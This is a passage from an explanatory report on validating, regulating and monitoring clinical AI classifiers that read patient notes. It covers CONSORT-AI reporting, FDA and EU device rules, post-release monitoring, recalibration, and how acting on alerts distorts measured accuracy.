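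In general medicine, Taj and colleagues found nine studies up to May 2026 in which clinicians used an AI system and researchers compared the results with usual care. Care processes consistently improved. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those were not randomised. In the fourth, an electrocardiogram trial, the effect was mainly in patients the algorithm had rated high risk. The reviewers treat this as a limitation, but it would also be expected if the software worked by drawing doctors' attention to those patients.

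Counts of trials depend heavily on what the reviewers include. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* lists 54 randomised trials, one of which tested whether adaptive text messages made people with diabetes and depression walk more. Adding the reviews' totals would count some trials twice and not show how many diagnostic classifiers have improved patients' health. None of these reviews lists a randomised trial in which a classifier that reads clinical notes reduced deaths or serious illness. The Kenyan trial of a language model, for example, found no detectable difference in treatment failure.

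### What CONSORT-AI asks for

CONSORT is the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, and CONSORT-AI adds 14 items for trials of AI. Under these, researchers should:

- state in the title or abstract that the intervention uses AI, what type of model it is and what it is for;
- explain where it fits in the patient's care and who will use it;
- give the criteria for including patients and, separately, for including input data, such as a minimum length of note;
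- describe how they connected the software to the hospital's systems;
- name the version of the algorithm;
- explain how they obtained the input data, what they did when data were missing or poor, and whether anyone had to prepare the data and with what expertise;
- specify the output and how it contributed to decisions;
- report an analysis of the software's errors, or explain why they did none;
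- say whether and how others can get access to the software or its code.

Several items on the general CONSORT checklist matter just as much for software. Researchers should define their outcomes in advance and report any later changes, state how many patients they analysed in each group and whether they kept patients in their original groups, and give both absolute and relative effects. "47% lower odds" and "5.8 percentage points lower, among 267 patients" describe the same opioid result, but the second makes its importance easier to judge.

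Afshar and colleagues completed the CONSORT-AI checklist although their study was not randomised, and marked the items on randomisation as not applicable. They also marked changes to outcomes as not applicable, even though their protocol defines the main outcome in two ways. A completed checklist helps readers find information in the report, but they still have to compare the report with the protocol.

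Many trials leave out details that a hospital would need to repeat them. Han and colleagues' review includes 63 trials published since the start of 2021, of which only 12 cited CONSORT-AI. The later cardiovascular trials reported a median of 57% of the guideline's 14 items, and none reported all of them. Common omissions were the algorithm's version, the criteria for input data and the analysis of errors. Without the version, a hospital cannot tell whether the product on sale is the one the researchers tested.

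## Approving a classifier and re-testing it after release

In the United States, whether a regulator checks a classifier's accuracy before it goes on sale depends on whether the software is legally a medical device, and software that reads notes may or may not be one.

### When note-reading software is a medical device

The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016, exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

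| Criterion | How a classifier that reads notes fares |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images or signals | Usually passes, unless it also uses something like a heart trace |
| It works on medical information | Passes, since this includes symptoms and discharge summaries |
| It supports a clinician's decision without directing it | Passes if it offers options, but may fail if it gives one specific diagnosis |
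| The clinician can check the basis for its advice | Fails if the decision is urgent or the reasoning is hidden |

The FDA's examples, reproduced in full in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), show that urgency affects whether software is regulated as a device. Software that searches a record for signs of sepsis or stroke and sends an alert is a device, partly because a clinician in a hurry cannot check its reasoning. Software that predicts heart attacks and strokes from blood pressure and smoking history may go unregulated, but it is a device if it predicts them for the next 24 hours.

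The imaginary clinic's diabetes classifier isn't used for urgent decisions, but it suggests a single action, an HbA1c test. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules in such cases if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The outcome would then depend on whether doctors can check the classifier's reasoning. The FDA recommends giving them a plain account of the data behind the software, the results of its validation studies and the facts that matter for each patient. One FDA example that fails this criterion is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases, but doctors cannot find out which parts of the record it uses or why it gave its advice. A neural network that displayed only "diabetes likely" would have the same problem.

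Software that meets all four criteria can reach hospitals without any FDA review of its accuracy. The agency's recommendation about validation studies does not specify that they should be prospective, so a hospital's own tests may be the only ones on live records.

Some hospitals also build their own classifiers, as the University of Wisconsin did for opioid misuse. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that regulators should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

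The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 does not exempt software whose reasoning a clinician can check. It puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least the second of four risk classes, and an independent body must review it. Makers must present clinical evidence, but they generally need a new clinical investigation only for implants and devices in the highest class, which includes software whose errors could cause death or irreversible harm. Many classifiers could therefore enter the European market on evidence from archived records. Great Britain kept rules based on older EU law, which put much diagnostic software in the lowest class, where makers certify their own products. Since June 2025 it has also had stricter requirements for monitoring devices in use.

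### Should regulators demand prospective data?

The FDA does not require prospective data for every device, and its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests accepts suitable archived samples. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes it as suggesting that approval "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". The discussion paper lists five ways to confirm performance: a test on past patients' data, a silent trial, conversations with actors playing patients, clinicians' judgement of real cases, and a prospective study. The evidence required would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

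None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is for discussion only and does not communicate expectations about evidence. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

The argument for requiring prospective data is that tests on archived records have failed to reveal serious problems. All twelve Stanford models scored lower on live records, the Toronto kidney model's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and a threshold that missed no archived breast cancers missed 15% of new ones.

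Some models lose little accuracy in live use. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) describes models that use notes and structured data to predict sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals. Their average AUROC was 94.8% on archived records and 94.2% in live use. Those figures are for predictions at discharge, when the record is nearly complete, so they don't show how well the models give early warning. Several of the researchers also worked for the company that developed the models. Even so, the size of the drop clearly varies between products, which is a reason to test each one live.

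The objections to requiring live testing are cost and time. The diabetes clinic needed about 6,950 patients to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. At 30 eligible patients a day, 250 days a year, enrolment would take about 11 months. If the maker released a new version every six months, the software would be replaced before the study ended. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment, though it also supports matching the evidence required to the risk.

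Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, argues that a study before release tests one fixed version of the software and can bankrupt a company before it sells anything, whereas monitoring after release can catch failures that nobody predicted. Its clients would benefit from lighter requirements, but its point about fixed versions is sound.

The FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that earlier FDA guidance already allowed something similar, but the agency has been reluctant to use it, and that some of the proposed monitoring may require new legal powers. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

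The trade exposes patients to any failures that remain at release, so it makes sense only if somebody detects them quickly. For many products, a silent trial would be a cheaper safeguard than a full prospective study. In Toronto, the software flagged every kidney, which would be obvious after a few weeks of running it with its scores hidden from clinicians. A short trial cannot measure sensitivity precisely for an uncommon condition, so regulators would still have to decide when that uncertainty is acceptable.

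### How much evidence exists

*Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (Ghimire, Chari and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,063 studies of prediction models and recorded what stage each model had reached.

| Furthest stage | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developed a model | 679 | 63.9% |
| Tested it on outside or later data | 332 | 31.2% |
| Released a usable tool, such as a web calculator | 34 | 3.2% |
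| Evaluated the model prospectively in the clinic | 15 | 1.4% |
| Measured its impact on care | 0 | 0% |
| Reported regulatory clearance or routine use | 3 | 0.3% |

The review also counts 51 studies (4.8%) that had prospective or trial data and tested the model on outside or later data. This is more than 15, probably because researchers can develop a model on data from a prospective study without running the model on new patients as they arrive.

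The average AUROC was 0.86 among the 451 studies that reported one, and also 0.86 among the 241 studies with outside or later tests. The two averages come from different sets of models, so they do not show how one model's performance changes when it is used at a new hospital. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a model that failed its outside test. The prediction interval, which estimates the range of results in a new setting, ran from 0.68 to 0.94. Ghimire and colleagues rated 962 studies at high risk of bias and none at low risk.

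Evidence about software already in use is even scarcer. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, screened 628 records and found 18 studies of how clinical AI performs, or how hospitals oversee it, after development. Only a few followed software in live use, mostly in radiology and in wealthy countries. The reviewers did not search regulators' databases or companies' own reports, so there may be more monitoring than the published studies show. The FDA's possible trade depends on monitoring, but there is little public evidence that hospitals do it well.

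### Watching a classifier without fresh labels

Labelling notes is slow, so most day-to-day monitoring uses data the hospital already has. The team can track how many notes arrive, how long they are, how often a run fails, the spread of scores and the share of patients flagged. One of the 18 studies reviewed by El Arab and colleagues monitored a blood-culture model alongside the share of cultures that were positive, the contamination rate and the number of admissions. These figures help a team work out whether the patients or the software has changed.

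The flag rate is the easiest of these to track, but a change in it can have more than one cause. Suppose the diabetes classifier normally flags 56 of every 1,000 patients, and the number rises to 84. More patients may have diabetes, or the classifier may be raising more false alarms, perhaps because a new note template mentions diabetes.

| Per 1,000 patients | Before | More diabetes | More false alarms |
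|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with diabetes | 20 | 57 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 16 | 46 | 16 |
| False alarms | 40 | 38 | 68 |
| All flags | 56 | 84 | 84 |
| Positive predictive value | 29% | 55% | 19% |

Testing 50 flagged patients would usually distinguish the two cases, because about 27 would have diabetes in the first and about 10 in the second.

*Longitudinal Model Shifts* cites a hospital that shut down its sepsis model during the COVID-19 pandemic after alerts more than doubled. The alert rate alone could not show whether the model had become less accurate or more patients were seriously ill. Shutting the model down may still have been right if staff could no longer respond to the alerts.

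A classifier can also become less accurate while its flag rate stays the same. If the diabetes classifier found 10 of the 20 patients with diabetes instead of 16, and raised 46 false alarms instead of 40, it would still flag 56 people. Detecting this drop in accuracy would require new labels.

### How often to relabel

Hospitals have no agreed schedule for re-testing classifiers after release. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, examined 25 reviews and found that they consistently recommend monitoring, but that the methods, the thresholds for action and the responses are poorly standardised. A team can instead base its schedule on how precise a result it needs.

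If the clinic tests 100 flagged patients a month, it can measure a positive predictive value of 29% to within about 9 percentage points. Pooling three months narrows that to about 5 points. Measuring sensitivity takes much more work because the team has to look for missed cases among unflagged patients. In the earlier example, even after blood tests for 970 unflagged patients, the estimate of sensitivity still ranged from 60% to 93%. A reasonable plan would be to check flagged patients monthly and a large random sample of unflagged patients once a year.

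Frequent checks also produce false warnings. If the team tests each monthly result against the expected value at the 5% significance level, a classifier that hasn't changed has a 46% chance of causing at least one warning in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Reacting only when the result is at least three standard errors away reduces that chance to about 3%, but the team will be slower to notice a small decline.

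Events such as a new note template, the arrival of AI scribes or an upgrade to the record system justify an extra check, even if none is due. One of the 18 studies linked harmful changes in model inputs to new laboratory methods, the source of admissions and the pandemic.

### When to recalibrate, retrain or withdraw

The team should first look for a fault in the data feed. If the software is receiving cut-off notes, retraining it would teach it to work with damaged text, and the problem would return when somebody repaired the feed.

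If the software still ranks patients well but its risk estimates are too high or too low, recalibration may be enough. This pattern appeared at the two German hospitals, where researchers trained six models on data from earlier years and tested them on later years, up to 2021. The AUROCs did not change significantly from year to year. Calibration shifted for the sepsis and delirium models but not for the kidney-injury models. Net benefit didn't change detectably, so the shift may not have affected decisions. The labels may partly explain the shift, because those for sepsis and delirium came from discharge codes and those for kidney injury from clinical criteria. If coding habits changed, the models could appear miscalibrated without any change in the patients.

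Recalibration needs relatively little data. The German researchers used Platt scaling, which fits a curve with two adjustable numbers to convert scores into risks. If the model gets worse at ranking patients, the problem is harder to fix, because no such curve can change their order. The team would need to retrain the model on recent labelled notes and then repeat the silent trial.

It makes sense to withdraw a classifier when it no longer does better than ordinary care and the team can't repair it quickly. The team can use net benefit to set this limit in advance. In the earlier example, doctors using their own judgement had a net benefit of about 0.010 at a threshold of 5%, and the classifier had 0.014. If the classifier still found 16 patients with diabetes per 1,000 but its false alarms rose from 40 to more than about 106, the doctors alone would have the higher net benefit. The hospital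 should also decide who has the authority to switch the software off, and keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails.

### What a new version changes

A new version of a classifier can change every accuracy figure, even if only the prompt was reworded. It may also need a new threshold, because a score of 0.6 might represent a different risk than it did in the previous version. Earlier findings about the data feed still apply if the feed is the same, but findings about how clinicians respond to flags may not, since clinicians could react differently to a tool that raises more false alarms or gives better explanations.

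A team that kept the notes from its silent trial can compare two versions of a classifier with little labeling. Suppose it runs both on 2,000 stored notes and they disagree on 60. Staff label those 60 and find that the new version is right on 40 and the old one on 20. The new version therefore gets 20 more notes right overall, because the two versions are either both right or both wrong on each of the other 1,940. This measures the difference between the versions, but not how accurate either one is. The team should also count missed cases and false alarms separately, since 20 more correct answers would be a poor reason to switch if the new version missed more patients.

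In a discussion paper, the FDA asks how regulators should handle changes that the supplier of a language model makes on its own initiative. One possibility is to repeat the tests the device passed before release, under a plan the FDA approved in advance. Innolitics suggests running a fixed set of tests every night to catch unannounced changes, and advises device makers to negotiate for notice of updates. Nightly tests on the same notes would reveal a change in the model but not in the hospital's patients or notes, so the hospital would still need to check live cases.

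### Should repeated local tests replace external validation?

External validation usually means testing a model on outside patients, often at another hospital. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, argue that hospitals should stop treating it as the decisive test. They propose "recurring local validation" instead, in which every hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and at regular intervals afterwards.

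A good result on an external test shows that a model works for one group of patients at one place and time. Researchers often test on whatever data are available rather than on data from patients like those the model will serve. They also tend to report AUROC, which does not measure whether a model improves decisions.

Youssef and colleagues also argue that many models should not work equally well everywhere. Some inputs describe how a hospital delivers care, such as which tests its doctors order, and these differ between hospitals. They write that if a model predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. The AUROC of the updated Epic sepsis model differed by 0.10 between two American health systems, which supports their argument.

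Under one proposal, a hospital would first test the model on its own past records, then run it on current patients without showing clinicians its output, and use the results to tune it. Afterwards the hospital would keep checking and updating the model, as companies outside medicine do with their software.

They consider the objection that a hospital without suitable data could safely adopt a model that worked well on a similar population. They reply that nobody has a validated way to measure how similar two populations are, and that two hospitals with similar patients may have different equipment and ways of working. They recommend a pilot phase even for such a model.

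Small hospitals would find testing harder because they see fewer cases. A hospital that admits 5,000 patients a year, 1% of whom have the condition, will see about 50 cases. If the classifier's sensitivity is 90%, a year of testing would measure it only to within about 8 percentage points either way, and the hospital would first have to find all 50 cases. Staff and money are also limited. Research in the 18-study review shows that hospitals differ substantially in how they evaluate and monitor AI, and that staffing, contracts and data links held back projects in Britain's National Health Service. If every hospital had to do its own testing, those with fewer staff might skip the tests or go without useful software. Hospitals with similar record systems could pool their results, but they would lose some of the local detail that the proposal is meant to provide.

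Local tests can also fail to reveal errors in a hospital's own labels. If its doctors often miss sepsis in young patients, and the labels depend on their diagnoses, a model tuned on those labels can pass every local test while missing the same patients. An outside team with different labels would have a better chance of noticing the problem.

Youssef and colleagues suggest that external validation may not be necessary. That seems to go too far, because one independent test can warn many hospitals. Michigan's 2021 test of the Epic sepsis model gave hundreds of other hospitals a reason to check it before running their own studies. External tests are good for rejecting weak products, while local tests are better for deciding whether a particular hospital should use a product that passes.

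### Why a working classifier can look as if it is failing

Repeated testing can also mislead when a classifier predicts an event that treatment can prevent. If a flag prompts treatment and the event never happens, the records show a false alarm. This matters for software that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate, and for sepsis software when early antibiotics may stop a patient from meeting the formal criteria. It doesn't affect the diabetes classifier much, because a flag won't change the result of a blood test a few days later.

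Suppose 100 of 1,000 ward patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. A classifier flags 80 of those 100 and 120 other patients. In a silent trial, staff do not see the flags. Once the flags are visible, staff treat every flagged patient, and the treatment prevents 40 of the 80 deteriorations expected among them.

| Per 1,000 patients | Silent trial | Staff act on flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and deteriorated | 80 | 40 |
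| Flagged and did not | 120 | 160 |
| Not flagged and deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged and did not | 780 | 780 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Patients who deteriorated | 100 | 60 |

The software is the same in both columns, and 40 patients are better off in the second. But its positive predictive value is half as high there, and its predicted risks look twice as high as they should be. If the treatment always prevented the predicted outcome, every flag would look like a false positive.

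Retraining on these records could harm patients. A new version would learn that people like the 200 flagged patients deteriorate only 20% of the time. If it flagged only patients with a risk above 30%, it might stop flagging them, and without the extra treatment, 40 more of every 200 would deteriorate. El Arab and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kim and others that found this kind of feedback can make a successful model appear to get worse, and that monitoring which accounts for it can avoid harmful retraining.

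Alerts can also make a classifier look better than it is, for example when a sepsis alert prompts the orders that make a patient count as septic. A hospital therefore can't assume that a classifier's true accuracy is higher than its measured accuracy.

The most reliable remedy is to hide a random share of the flags and measure what happens to those patients under ordinary care. If the hospital hid one flag in ten for 10,000 patients, it would have 200 hidden flags and could estimate the positive predictive value to within about 7 percentage points. But about 80 of those 200 patients would deteriorate, and treatment could have prevented 40 of those cases. Hiding flags is therefore hard to justify once the hospital knows the treatment works. It is easier to justify in the first months of use, when nobody knows whether the flags help, and the comparison can also serve as a randomised trial of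 the software.

If no flags are hidden from staff, the team can study flagged patients whom staff did not treat. Suppose staff treat 150 of the 200 and leave 50 untreated. If the 50 are typical of the 200, about 20 of them will deteriorate, which gives the correct figure of 40%. But staff probably leave untreated the patients who look well, and if only 10 deteriorate, the estimate is again 20%. Statistical weighting can correct for differences that staff recorded, such as age or blood pressure, but not for a nurse's unrecorded impression that a patient looked fine. The method also fails if staff treat everyone the software flags.

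For some conditions, reviewers can judge whether a patient was already ill when the software flagged them, instead of waiting for the predicted event. A flag would count as correct if the patient had a confirmed infection, even if they never developed organ failure. Reviewers should not know which patients the software flagged. Some cases will remain uncertain because early antibiotics can make a culture negative.

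The team can also track how often unflagged patients deteriorate, since their care should be much the same as before. In the table, 20 of 800 unflagged patients (2.5%) deteriorate in both columns. If that share rose to 5%, the classifier might be missing more cases, or the ward might be admitting sicker patients. The team would still need one of the other methods to detect an increase in false alarms.
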